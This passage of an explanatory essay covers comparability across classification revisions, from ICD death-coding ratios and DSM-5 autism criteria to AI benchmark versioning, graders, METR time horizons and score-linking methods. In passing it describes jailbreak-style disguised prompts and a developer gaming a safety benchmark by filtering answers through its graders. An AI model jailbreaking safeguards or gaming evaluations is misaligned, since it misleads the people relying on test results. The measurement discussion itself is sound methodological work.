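The figure of 458 is imprecise. Anderson and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.6947 to 0.7016 for the ratio, so the remaining fall could be anywhere from about 140 to 770 deaths. CDC's final ratio gives a fall of about 385. Pneumonia deaths barely changed by any of these figures, but a newspaper should not report any one of them as the number of lives saved.

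### Where a ratio stops working

A comparability ratio describes the deaths that statisticians coded under both revisions, and it can become outdated quickly. Between 1996 and 1998, deaths recorded under ICD-9 as Alzheimer's disease rose from 21,397 to 22,725. Deaths recorded as presenile dementia, nearly all of which would count as Alzheimer's disease under ICD-10, rose much faster, from 11,877 to 15,672. Adding the two categories for 1998 and dividing by the Alzheimer's figure gives a ratio of about 1.69, compared with 1.55 from the 1996 deaths. Anderson and colleagues thought the ratio for 1999 could be as high as 1.8 or 1.9.

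Applying the 1996 ratio to the 1998 figure would give about 35,300 deaths, but the two categories add up to about 38,400. The missing 3,100 would look like part of a real increase in 1999. Deaths from just before the change are therefore the best ones to code twice, although statisticians have had the least time to prepare for them.

CDC warns that ratios for the whole population may also be wrong for particular ages, races or sexes. For example, the ratio for congenital malformations is 0.85 for people of all ages but 0.91 for infants, so using the general ratio for infants would make the adjusted figure too low.

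This can happen even if coders apply every rule the same way for everyone. Influenza made up less than 1% of the deaths in the influenza and pneumonia category. If it made up half the deaths in some group, that group's ratio would be about 0.85, the average of 1.01 for influenza and 0.70 for pneumonia, and the change would come only from the mix of causes.

People use national ratios for local figures anyway, usually because they have nothing better. Michigan publishes a table of ratios with its death statistics and warns that figures from the two editions are not comparable without them. Its ratios for Alzheimer's disease and kidney disease, 1.55 and 1.23, match the preliminary American results rather than the final ones. Anyone who publishes an adjusted figure should therefore state which version of the ratio they used.

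### What a ratio near 1 can hide

The ratio measures only the net change. Suppose that coders classify 1,000 deaths under both editions and then look at one disease:

| | New edition: this disease | New edition: another cause | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old edition: this disease | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Old edition: another cause | 30 | 870 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The disease has 100 deaths under each edition, so its comparability ratio is 1, even though 30 of the original deaths have left the category and 30 others have replaced them. The total is still comparable, but a researcher studying who dies of the disease would see a partly different group of people.

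Two further measures, sensitivity and specificity, show these flows. Both treat the new edition as the standard, which is a convention and does not mean that its classification is always correct. Sensitivity is the share of the deaths the new edition assigns to the disease that the old edition also assigned there, which in the example is 70 out of 100, or 0.70. Specificity is the share of all the other deaths that the old edition also kept out of the category, which is 870 out of 900, or 0.97.

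Richardson (2006), in *The impact on relative risk estimates of inconsistencies between ICD-9 and ICD-10*, calculated both measures from a more complete version of the American file, with 2,296,922 deaths from 1996 coded under both editions. Across 130 categories, sensitivity ranged from 0.26 to 1.00, while specificity was always above 0.98. The ratios in this selection follow from Richardson's counts:

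| Cause of death | Both editions | ICD-9 only | ICD-10 only | Ratio | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malnutrition | 2,492 | 1,015 | 1,043 | 1.01 | 0.705 |
| Kidney cancer | 10,720 | 348 | 308 | 1.00 | 0.972 |
| Pneumonia | 55,687 | 26,615 | 1,485 | 0.69 | 0.974 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 20,597 | 695 | 13,070 | 1.58 | 0.612 |
| Other land transport accidents | 678 | 51 | 1,932 | 3.58 | 0.260 |

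Malnutrition closely resembles the invented example. Its total hardly changed, but about 29% of the deaths coded as malnutrition under ICD-9 were coded to other causes under ICD-10. In the smaller file that Anderson and colleagues used, kidney cancer had 9,521 deaths under each edition, so its ratio was 1.0000, but Richardson's counts show that hundreds of deaths had moved into the category and hundreds had moved out.

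Sensitivity can also mislead. It is 0.974 for pneumonia because nearly all the deaths that remained in the category had been there before, and it doesn't count the 26,615 that left. Specificity does count them, but it is still 0.988 because they are few compared with the more than two million deaths from other causes. The safest practice is to publish all four numbers in the two-by-two table so that readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

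Richardson was mainly concerned with studies that follow workers across a revision. Suppose a chemical doubles the risk of dying from kidney failure, and a factory stopped using it years ago. Most of the exposed workers might have died while ICD-9 was in force, and most of the unexposed ones after the change to ICD-10. In the extreme case, where all the exposed workers' deaths were coded under ICD-9 and all the unexposed workers' deaths under ICD-10, researchers would find a risk only 1.44 times as high instead of twice as high, because ICD-9 coding missed many deaths that ICD-10 counts as kidney failure. With the groups reversed, the risk would appear almost 2.8 times as high. For lung cancer, the error would be at most about 2%.

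For the causes with poor comparability, Richardson recommends coding all the deaths to one edition. This works better than applying a ratio because it puts each death in the right group, but researchers need copies of the original certificates and a trained coder. Similarly, an AI developer could run an old and a new test on the same model only if it had kept the old test.

### The merger of Asperger's disorder into autism

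The American Psychiatric Association faced a similar question when DSM-5 combined several diagnoses into autism spectrum disorder. DSM-IV had distinguished autistic disorder from Asperger's disorder, which doctors diagnosed in people with social difficulties and narrow interests but no general delay in language. It also had a residual category, "pervasive developmental disorder not otherwise specified". A DSM-5 diagnosis requires difficulties in three areas of social communication and at least two of four kinds of restricted or repetitive behaviour. Many families feared that their children would lose the diagnosis, and with it their services.

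Two studies in 2012 produced very different estimates of how many people would still qualify for a diagnosis. James McPartland and colleagues used the symptom checklists from the DSM-IV field trial. Catherine Lord and colleagues, whose work was reported in Psychiatric News, used three sets of more detailed records, including long interviews with parents.

| | McPartland and colleagues | Lord and colleagues |
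|---|---|---|
| People with an existing diagnosis on the autism spectrum | 657 | 4,453 |
| Share of them who met the proposed criteria | 61% | 91% |
| People with other diagnoses | 276 | 690 |
| Share of them whom the proposed criteria excluded | 95% | 53% |

McPartland and colleagues found that people with milder diagnoses would be more likely to lose them under the new criteria. About 76% of people with autistic disorder met the criteria, but only 25% of those with Asperger's disorder and 28% of those in the residual category did.

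The last row of the table suggests why the studies differed. Lord and colleagues counted a criterion as met if a parent reported just one relevant behaviour. Nearly everyone with an existing diagnosis qualified, but so did almost half of the children with other conditions, such as language disorders. When they required two behaviours for each criterion, from either the interview or a clinician's observation, 88% of existing cases qualified and 66% of the other children were excluded.

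*Validation of proposed DSM-5 criteria for autism spectrum disorder* (2011) found a similar effect using symptom questionnaires that parents and other caregivers had completed about 14,744 siblings from families with at least one autistic child. About 81% of the siblings with a diagnosis met the draft criteria, but requiring one fewer symptom raised this to 93%. How researchers translate a written criterion into a score could easily produce a difference of that size.

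The results also depended on the records. The old checklists contained items written for DSM-IV, so a person might fail a new criterion only because nobody had asked about the behaviour. *APA Rebuts Study on Autism* (Martin, 2012) reports that the group responsible for the new criteria rejected McPartland's findings partly because the data were 18 years old. The objection also applies to some degree to Lord's study, because the interviews she used were largely designed around DSM-IV.

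Susan Swedo, who chaired the group, argued that researchers had to do new examinations of children under both manuals, according to The Transmitter's *New report finds DSM-5 criteria unlikely to exclude many*. This is the psychiatric equivalent of double coding. Early results from almost 300 children at two field trial sites showed that DSM-5 missed a handful of cases that DSM-IV identified, but also identified some that DSM-IV missed. Kristen D'Eramo and her colleagues got a less reassuring result at a clinic in Connecticut. Of the 107 children they diagnosed under DSM-IV, 17 did not meet the DSM-5 criteria, and no child met only the DSM-5 criteria. Sixteen of the 17 were in DSM-IV's residual category.

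Fred Volkmar, who worked with McPartland, pointed out that ordinary clinics might get different results from research centres, because DSM-5 does not require doctors to use the specialised interviews and observations researchers use. He was right that a careful field trial cannot settle what will happen in practice. The effect of a revision is easier to measure with death certificates, because statisticians can recode the same written record they use for the official figures.

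### A clause for existing diagnoses

A clause in DSM-5 about existing diagnoses dealt with much of the immediate risk to patients. Autism Speaks' *DSM-5 and autism* explains that people with a well-established DSM-IV diagnosis of autistic disorder, Asperger's disorder or the residual condition should receive the new diagnosis. MGH Clay Center's *DSM-5* describes a boy whose parents learned that he would not need a new evaluation.

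The clause is good for patients, but it makes the statistics harder to interpret. The CDC compared the old and new definitions using data on more than 300,000 American children who were eight in 2014. According to Disability Scoop's *Evolving Definition Of Autism Prompts Questions About Prevalence*, 18% fewer children qualified under the DSM-5 criteria alone, but only 4% fewer when the CDC also counted children who already had a diagnosis.

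Most of the break in the figures could therefore appear some years after the revision. The eight-year-olds of 2014 included many children diagnosed under DSM-IV, but later groups would include fewer and eventually none. If nothing else changed, the recorded rate would fall gradually over several years as the clause covered fewer children. A gradual fall would be much easier to mistake for a real decline in autism than a sudden drop in the year of the revision. Publishing one series with the preserved diagnoses and another without them would show readers how much those diagnoses add to the rate.

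The 4% is also a net figure. The two groups of children in CDC's comparison overlapped by about 86%, so more children changed status than the totals suggest.

### How much of the rise in autism came from reporting

Recorded autism has risen greatly in recent decades, and changes in classification are one possible reason. Denmark changed its diagnostic criteria in 1994, when it moved from ICD-8 to ICD-10. In 1995, its national register began to include diagnoses from outpatient visits. Live Science's *Autism's Rise* explains that the register had previously counted only patients admitted to hospital, and that many autistic children are never admitted.

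Hansen, Schendel and Parner (2015), in *Explaining the Increase in the Prevalence of Autism Spectrum Disorders*, followed all 677,915 children born in Denmark from 1980 to 1991 until the end of 2011. Doctors diagnosed 3,956 of them with autism, 95% after 1995. A child born in 1980 was 14 when the criteria changed, while one born in 1991 was about three. The younger child therefore spent much more of childhood under the new criteria and was more likely to enter the register, even if autism was equally common in both birth years.

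To estimate the size of this effect, Hansen and colleagues compared the rates of diagnosis before and after each change among children born at the same time, as Aarhus University describes. They then calculated how much of the rise in autism each change could explain:

| Change in reporting | Share of the rise explained | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| New diagnostic criteria alone | 33% | 0% to 70% |
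| Outpatient diagnoses alone | 42% | 14% to 69% |
| Both changes | 60% | 33% to 87% |

The separate shares add up to more than 60% because the two effects overlap. The changes came only a year apart, so their effects are difficult to separate, and the new criteria alone could have explained anything from none of the rise to most of it.

Erik Parner, one of the researchers, stressed that 40% of the rise was still unexplained and that the search for its causes should continue. Greater awareness among parents and doctors could account for some of this remainder, so it is not an estimate of how much autism itself increased. If awareness grew quickly in the mid-1990s, the method could also have attributed part of its effect to the new criteria or the new register.

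Hansen and colleagues had to infer the revision's effect from its timing, because each diagnosis in the register followed only the criteria in use at the time. If Danish psychiatrists had assessed even a few hundred children under both sets of criteria in 1994, researchers could have measured the effect of the new criteria separately from the change to the register.

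## Keeping AI evaluation results comparable across versions

Two changes made Denmark's autism figures hard to interpret, and as many as six things may have changed between two published AI test results: the definition of the category, the test items, the tools and prompts around the model, the grader, the threshold for a rating, and the model itself. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, expresses a similar idea as an equation in which a score depends on the model, the benchmark and its version, the prompting method, the computation the model may use, the judge and the date. If a score is 62% one year and 71% the next, readers cannot tell from the numbers which of these is responsible.

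### Six sources of incomparability

Eticas changed a definition in version 3.0.0 when it broadened its category for leaks of personal data. Small distinctions inside a category also affect results. Galdon Clavell and colleagues grade a leak more strictly if the model memorised the data in training than if a user put it into the conversation. A leak rate of 40% gets the worst severity score for memorised data but a milder one for data from the conversation. An editor who merged the two kinds of leak would have to choose one scale, and some models' grades would change.

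Test designers sometimes replace or remove questions. Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge across many disciplines, came out in early 2025. Its makers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. In autumn 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 on Humanity's Last Exam, with tools, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported 68% for Claude Opus 5.5 on HLE-Diamond. Readers can't tell from those figures how much better Fable is, because the questions differ as well as the models. Scores on the new version should be higher if the makers mainly removed questions with wrong answer keys, and lower if they mainly removed easy questions.

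The tools and prompts around a model can matter just as much. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, but 70.3% with the standard setup. Mowshowitz quotes both figures from the test's organiser, ARC Prize, and also reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup. Comparing the highest published scores would put Astra 21 points ahead of Fable, but with the standard setup it was almost nine points behind.

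Both of Astra's scores are useful, but for different purposes. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) distinguishes comparisons of models, which require the same tools and prompts for every model, from comparisons of complete agent systems, whose developers may choose their own tools under common rules. It would be fair to compare Astra's 100% with Fable's score in a setup that Anthropic had adapted.

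AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark, has changed its graders and categories between versions:

| | Version 0.5 (April 2024) | Version 1.0 (December 2024) | Version 1.4 (in use by October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard categories | 13, with tests for 7 | 12, with tests for all | 12 |
| Grader | Llama Guard, a single model from Meta | A group of models that MLCommons tuned for the task | A group of models, with a separate threshold for each hazard |
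| Size limit for "accessible" models | Under 15 billion parameters | Under 15 billion | Up to 31 billion |

The details of version 0.5 come from *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Mattson, 2024) and AIwire's *MLCommons Announces AI Safety v0.5 Proof of Concept* (2024). *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0. The last column draws on *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), which uses version 1.4 as the baseline for a related test. That test covers eleven of the twelve hazards, leaving out specialised advice on matters such as health and law.

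When unsafe answers are rare, a new grader can greatly change the reported rate of unsafe answers. Suppose that 1% of a model's answers are unsafe, and that the grader catches all of them but also flags 3% of the safe ones. The reported rate is then about 4%. If a better grader flags only 1% of the safe answers, the reported rate falls to about 2%, and the same model seems twice as safe. Ghosh and colleagues designed their graders to miss as few unsafe answers as possible and accepted more false alarms. Maple and colleagues still found in 2026 that AI judges tended to flag safe answers.

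AILuminate's thresholds also move, but by design. MLCommons divides a model's rate of unsafe answers by that of a reference system. A ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 earns the grade "Good", and one from 1.5 up to 3 earns "Fair". The reference is the weaker of the two best-scoring accessible models, which are fairly open models below a size limit. If a model and the reference both give unsafe answers 2% of the time, the model is graded "Good". Once better accessible models bring the reference rate down to 1%, the same model is graded "Fair".

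Ghosh and colleagues expect and want this, because it raises the standard as the technology improves. A rising standard suits a buyer comparing a model with what is available today, but it is much less useful to a researcher tracking one model over several years. The higher size limit probably makes the standard rise faster. Only the top grade, "Excellent", has a fixed cut-off, at 0.1% unsafe answers.

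Finally, two results under the same model name may come from different models. For its capability tests, OpenAI uses a version that rarely refuses on safety grounds, which may be a separate variant from the one it releases. This is sensible because refusals would hide what the model can do, but the variant's scores are not comparable with outsiders' tests of the public product. Ghosh and colleagues add that a company may have added extra safeguards to a model that testers reach through its online service.

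### OpenAI's missing levels

OpenAI rated models Low, Medium, High or Critical in each category under the 2023 version of its Preparedness Framework. The 2025 version kept only High and Critical. OpenAI said in its change log that the lower two levels "were not operationally involved" in its work under the framework. This is largely true of release decisions, because only a High or Critical rating prevented a release.

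But an old Medium has no exact successor. The nearest equivalent is "below High", which also includes every model that would once have been Low. Changes to the categories make some ratings harder still to translate:

| Rating in 2023 | Nearest equivalent in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Medium for cybersecurity | Below High for cybersecurity, if the two High thresholds match |
| Medium for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Below High for biological and chemical; no rating for the rest |
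| Medium for model autonomy | Below High for self-improvement; no rating for the other two parts |
| Medium for persuasion | None |

Even the first row needs careful reading, because OpenAI also changed the definition of High. In version 2, a High capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and a Critical one creates a new kind of threat.

Outsiders mainly lost early warning. Ratings that would have risen from Low to Medium to High now stay at "below High" until they reach High, so the change looks sudden. OpenAI still had some use for the middle of the scale, because in June 2025, two months after it dropped Medium, it was describing its models as approaching High for biology. The company publishes test results for each tracked category at major releases, and outsiders can partly rebuild the missing level from any test the company used both before and after the change.

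### METR's two series

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the research organisation METR explains how it measures AI models by their time horizon. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which it expects a model to succeed half the time.

Models soon became too capable for the first set of tasks. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. Version 1.1, from January 2026, has more long tasks and leaves out some flawed ones. METR keeps the old and new series on the same page, and some models appear in both, so readers can see how the new tasks affected the results.

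Costa compared the two series for seven models. Each doubling of the time horizon under version 1.0 corresponded to about 1.21 doublings under version 1.1 (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39). If one model's horizon was four times another's under version 1.0, it would be about 5.3 times the other's under version 1.1.

This affects claims about the speed of progress. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that METR originally estimated a doubling every seven months. The post uses version 1.1 to estimate a doubling time of about 3.5 months for models since 2024. The new tasks account for part of the difference. By Costa's figure, a doubling time of seven months on the old tasks would be 5.8 months (7 ÷ 1.206) on the new ones, without any change in the models.

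Most of the difference therefore has another cause, probably that the newer estimate covers only recent models. METR's first report had already suggested that progress might have sped up in 2024 to a doubling every three to five months. Converted back to the old tasks, the newer estimate of 3.5 months becomes about 4.2 months, which is within that range. The acceleration seems real, but comparing 3.5 months directly with seven would overstate it.

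### Version pinning and the results record

Version pinning means recording with each result the exact version of the classification, test and grading rules that produced it. Galdon Clavell and colleagues treat it as part of their audit method. A full record also has to identify the model and its setup. This one is invented, and its Model C will appear again in the worked example below:

| Field | Entry |
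|---|---|
| Model | Model C, build of March 3, usual safeguards on |
| Category | Cyber misuse, identifier 4821, version 1 |
| Test items | Set 1, 200 unpublished prompts (150 phishing, 50 intrusion) |
| Tools and prompts | No tools; standard system prompt, version 2 |
| Effort | Medium reasoning setting; one answer per prompt |
| Grader | Version 1.3; flags 1% of safe answers, misses 5% of unsafe ones |
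| Result | 44 unsafe answers out of 200 (22%) |
| Threshold and rating | Rules version 1: "acceptable" below 25% |
| Date and stored answers | March 10; archive 0117 |

Some of these details have to stay secret. MLCommons does not reveal which models do its grading, because a developer could use them to filter a chatbot's answers and get a perfect score without making the chatbot perfectly safe. It could still publish a version number and the graders' error rates. Under the checklist in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), designers should report how much scores vary between versions of the grader and explain how and when they will add new risks.

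AI safety tests could also copy how *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for translation between Japanese and English, keeps scores comparable. It compares each new model with a fixed set of 20 others, and its designers state in advance which version changes leave scores comparable.

Pinning lets readers see that two results came from different versions, but it does not help them convert one into the other. The record also becomes less useful once a company withdraws a model, because nobody outside the company can then repeat the test.

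### Testing the same models twice

The closest equivalent of double coding is to run the old and new tests on the same models. The jailbreak benchmark has a similar design. Maple and colleagues gave eight open models 264 harmful requests, first as written and then disguised by known jailbreak techniques, which are ways of wording a prompt to get round a model's safeguards. The hazards and graders stayed the same. On average, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%.

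However, adding the average increase of 7.57 points to each model's old score would give badly wrong results for most of them. The increase was about 21 points for the three smaller models, while three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe answers to the disguised requests. A test of the same models under both versions should therefore report each model's results, just as a bridge-coding study should report the flows behind its comparability ratio.

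It also takes more models than people usually have. Costa calculates that seven models were enough to reliably detect a stretching or compression of about 25% in METR's scale, but that detecting a 10% change would take about 31 models. Testers could use fewer if they deliberately chose models ranging from weak to strong. They also need to run each model on each task several times, as METR does with six attempts, because a model may succeed once and fail the next time.

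Old models can be hard to obtain, and old tests can be expensive to run. The method fails completely if the models now all score about the same on the old test, because those scores then provide no useful comparison with the new ones.

### Re-grading stored answers

If only the definition or the grading has changed, testers can regrade the models' stored answers without running the models again. METR did something similar in March 2026, when it found a mistake in its curve-fitting. It still had the results of every attempt, so it did not have to run the tasks again. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on older ones. METR also keeps a dated list of updates, which helps readers who find that a figure they copied in February is different in April.

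The newer AILuminate standard makes verdicts easier to update. Graders score how far an answer legitimises harm and how far it enables harm, and a threshold for each hazard turns these scores into a verdict. If MLCommons moved a threshold, it could recalculate the verdicts from stored scores without grading the answers again.

If testers change how they assign answers to categories, they need the full text of earlier answers to regrade them. AILuminate version 1.0 counts an unsafe answer under the hazard that its prompt was meant to test. Ghosh and colleagues point out that a prompt about defamation can lead to an answer that defames nobody but helps with a crime. Regraders could move that answer to the right category if testers had kept its text. An archive of such answers needs strong security because it may include working instructions for crimes.

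Re-grading stored answers cannot show how a model would have responded to prompts it was never given. If a new definition of cyber misuse includes attacks on AI agents, and the old prompts never mentioned agents, the stored answers will contain almost no examples of such attacks. Researchers had the same difficulty when they applied the DSM-5 criteria for autism to old symptom checklists.

### Anchor items and linear linking

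Anchor items are test questions or tasks that stay the same from one version of an evaluation to the next. Suppose a model scores 60% on the anchor items both before and after the evaluation is updated, while its overall score falls from 60% to 45%. This means the new items are harder, and the model has probably not got worse.

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains that educational testers link exams through either common questions or common test-takers. AI testers can use both methods together because an AI model can take every version of an exam, which students can rarely do.

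The simplest conversion between two tests is a straight line:

g(new score) = α + β × g(old score) + error

Here g puts the scores on a suitable scale, α is the shift between the tests, and β is how much the new test stretches or compresses the differences between models. Testers estimate α and β from models that took both tests, and can then estimate a new-test score for a model that took only the old test. If β is 1, every model's score moves by the same amount on that scale.

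The result can depend heavily on that scale. Costa compared six models on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. With ordinary percentages, β was 1.31, so the new test seemed to stretch the differences between models by almost a third. On the logit scale, which replaces a score p with the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), β was 0.98, so the differences barely changed.

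The logit scale accounts for percentages stopping at 100. A model that goes from 90% to 95% has halved its errors, while one that goes from 50% to 55% has cut them by only a tenth. This is a good reason to prefer logits for high scores, but six models are too few to prove that logits are right here. MMLU-Pro also requires more reasoning, so the line relates scores that measure somewhat different abilities.

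Anchor items are informative only for models whose ability is close to the items' difficulty. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) builds a set of anchors for each category and keeps only items that at least one model in a reference group passes between 20% and 80% of the time. A much stronger model may still pass nearly all of them. The proposed solution is to generate new items near that model's limit and place them on the existing scale, which seems better than starting again with a new test.

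### One scale for many benchmarks

Sometimes no single test covers both the old and new models, but a chain of tests does. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of all the possible pairs of model and benchmark. Their formula is:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α (a different quantity from the α in the linking formula) is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The S-shaped function σ turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%.

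The study estimated the capability of the original GPT-4 at 1.60 and that of GPT-5, on its high setting, at 2.65. For an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula predicts scores of about 23% for GPT-4 and 88% for GPT-5. The study's method finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit the known scores. This makes it possible to compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as results from other models connect their benchmarks.

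The research organisation Epoch AI uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The index's units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI set the scale using two models, as the freezing and boiling points of water set a thermometer's. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5, on its medium setting, 150. Epoch AI's rough plan is to keep those two scores as it adds benchmarks. Other models' scores can still change because Epoch AI periodically updates the data, as its *Methodology* explains, so anyone who quotes the index should give the date.

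The method needs overlap between the benchmarks used to test different models. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says the index includes only models with results on at least four benchmarks. Few models have been tested on new benchmarks, and most of those do badly, so Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of these tests. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI prices, reduces this problem by fitting a set of anchor benchmarks first and holding them fixed, so that a few scores on a new test cannot distort the scale connecting older and newer models.

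The main drawback for risk categories is that the scale has only one dimension. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. *Frontier Lag* (2026) quotes Epoch AI's warning that specialised models can get low scores "despite being very capable within their domain". A model trained for hacking might get an unremarkable score on a general scale. Evaluators could avoid this by building a scale from cybersecurity tests alone, if enough models have taken them.

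Splitting a category can also distort the scale. If an editor splits one benchmark into two similar halves, each half counts as a full benchmark, so the same questions get twice the weight. Ho and colleagues suggest using results for individual questions instead, but these are not published for many benchmarks.

### When the old test is saturated or leaked

A saturated test no longer separates the best models, and a leaked one has turned up in a model's training data. These are the most serious problems for comparability, because they damage the old results on which every link depends:

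| Remedy | Saturated old test | Leaked old test |
|---|---|---|
| Version pinning | Still identifies the test | Still identifies the test, but readers need a note about the leak |
| Testing the same models twice | Strong models all score near 100%, so their old scores cannot predict their new ones | Models that saw the answers have old scores that are too high |
| Re-grading | Corrects the grading but leaves the test too easy | Leaves the effect of the leak in place |
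| Anchor items | The anchors no longer separate strong models | Models pass the anchors from memory, so the new items look too hard |
| One scale | Works if enough models have also taken harder tests | Overestimates models that saw the answers |

Within weeks of introducing version 1.1, METR described the new tasks as nearly saturated in its February 2026 report. Since May, it has warned on its website that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The method of analysis also matters more near the top of the range. When METR tried several reasonable ways of fitting a curve to the results of Claude Opus 4.6, the longest estimated time horizon was about 1.5 times the shortest.

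Leaks are harder to recognise. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and most models score about the same when these are left out. But leaving them out reduced the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from almost 12 hours to just over seven. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop came from a few tasks of a kind this model is especially good at. A gap between results on public and private items is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove a leak.

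The best protection is to link the versions early. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, so testers could not use that score to work out how it should rank on the harder version that OpenAI built. If testers introduce a new version while the best models still score below about 80% on the old one, they can compare the two across most of the range. They should also keep some items private from the start. MLCommons keeps the 12,000 prompts of AILuminate's official test confidential and has reserve prompts that it can rotate in. If it replaced only some of the prompts each time, the rest could serve as anchors.

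### A worked example: splitting a cyber-misuse category

In a hypothetical example, a developer tests for cyber misuse with 200 prompts. Of these, 150 are requests for help with phishing (tricking people into giving away passwords and similar information) and 50 are requests for help with breaking into computers. Version 2 splits the category into "phishing" and "intrusion", with 100 prompts each. The phishing test keeps 100 of the old phishing prompts. The intrusion test keeps all 50 old intrusion prompts and adds 50 new ones.

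The grader and setup stay the same, and the developer reuses the stored answers to the old prompts. Five models, A to E in order of release, have results under both versions. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers, so lower is better:

| Model | Version 1: all cyber misuse | Version 1: phishing prompts | Version 1: intrusion prompts | Version 2: phishing | Version 2: intrusion | Version 2: both together |
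|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 32.5% | 40% | 10% | 41% | 14% | 27.5% |
| B | 27.0% | 32% | 12% | 31% | 18% | 24.5% |
| C | 22.0% | 24% | 16% | 25% | 23% | 24.0% |
| D | 17.0% | 16% | 20% | 17% | 29% | 23.0% |
| E | 12.0% | 8% | 24% | 8% | 36% | 22.0% |

Suppose the developer had switched to version 2 after Model C and published only the overall figures. The series would have been 32.5%, 27%, 22%, 23%, 22%, and readers would have thought progress had stopped. Under version 1, the rate would have kept falling to 12%. Progress would have seemed to stop mainly because intrusion prompts went from a quarter of the test to half.

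| Trend from A to E | Version 1 | Version 2 | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing help falls | 40% to 8% | 41% to 8% | Yes |
| Intrusion help rises | 10% to 24% | 14% to 36% | The direction does, but the level changes |
| Overall cyber misuse falls | 32.5% to 12% | 27.5% to 22% | The direction does, but most of the improvement disappears |

The rise in intrusion help is the most worrying result, and it didn't show in the overall figure for version 1. Unsafe answers rose from 5 to 12 on the 50 old prompts, which could be partly chance, but the rise from 14 to 36 on the 100 prompts in version 2 is much harder to attribute to chance.

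Anchor items also let the developer continue the old series. Phishing made up 75% of version 1 and intrusion 25%. For Model D, the developer can use these shares to weight the new phishing rate and the rate on the 50 old intrusion prompts: 0.75 × 17% + 0.25 × 20% = 17.75%. This is close to the 17% Model D scored on the full old test.

Linear linking works in the other direction. Suppose that the developer withdrew another model, Model Z, before writing version 2. Model Z had given unsafe answers to 14% of the old intrusion prompts. The best straight line through the other five models, using ordinary percentages, is:

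new intrusion rate = 1.52 × old intrusion rate − 1.0

This gives Model Z an estimated rate of about 20% under version 2. The developer should label it as an estimate, because it is based on only five models and half of the new test consists of the old prompts, which makes the fit look better.

If the developer had stored only the overall scores, it could still have fitted a line to predict the new intrusion rate from the old overall rate. That line would account for 98% of the variation in the five models' intrusion rates. But it slopes downwards, which implies that a model with fewer unsafe answers overall gives more help with intrusion. The slope is negative only because phishing help fell in these models while intrusion help rose. The line would give a badly wrong estimate for a model that gave less help with both, so a close fit doesn't prove that two tests measure the same thing.

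### Rules for comparable results

These rules would prevent most of the failures above:

| Rule | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| Publish the raw rate and the number of test items beside every grade or level. | A moving reference or a dropped level, such as OpenAI's Medium, makes old ratings impossible to translate. |
| Publish a full results record, including the tools and prompts. | Readers rank models by scores from different setups, as they could with ARC-AGI-3. |
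| Change one part of a test at a time, or measure the effect of each change separately. | Nobody can tell whether new categories or a new grader changed the scores. |
| Run both versions on models ranging from weak to strong before the best ones pass about 80% on the old test. | The old test becomes saturated before anyone has linked it to the new one. |
| Keep private anchor items in every category and compare results on them with results on public items. | A leak makes models look better than they are and distorts the link. |
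| Store every answer securely, with its prompt and grade. | A category splits, and only the old totals remain. |
| Recalculate old results where there is a sound link, and show a gap in the graph where there is none. | A different mix of prompts looks like a change in the models. |

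## Where AI differs from disease

Many of these rules come from medical statistics, and AI models differ from diseases and deaths in ways that could make the rules fail. There are few models, new ones appear every few weeks, models and their developers can respond to a test, and the danger a model poses depends partly on what other people do.

### New models every few weeks

WHO changes the codes that countries use for international reporting at most once every five years. AI developers release new models much more often. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, followed by cards for Opus 5 on July 24, for version 5.1 of Fable and Mythos on September 1, and for Opus 5.5 on September 22. It announced the next pair on November 9 in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). These releases came three to seven weeks apart. At that pace, the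 company would make almost fifty releases in five years, and a category written at the start of that period might be useless for the models released at the end.

A new model is usually more like a new patient than a new disease. Influenza viruses change every year, but doctors still file the cases under influenza. Similarly, a model that finds software flaws somewhat better than its predecessor still belongs in the existing cyber category.

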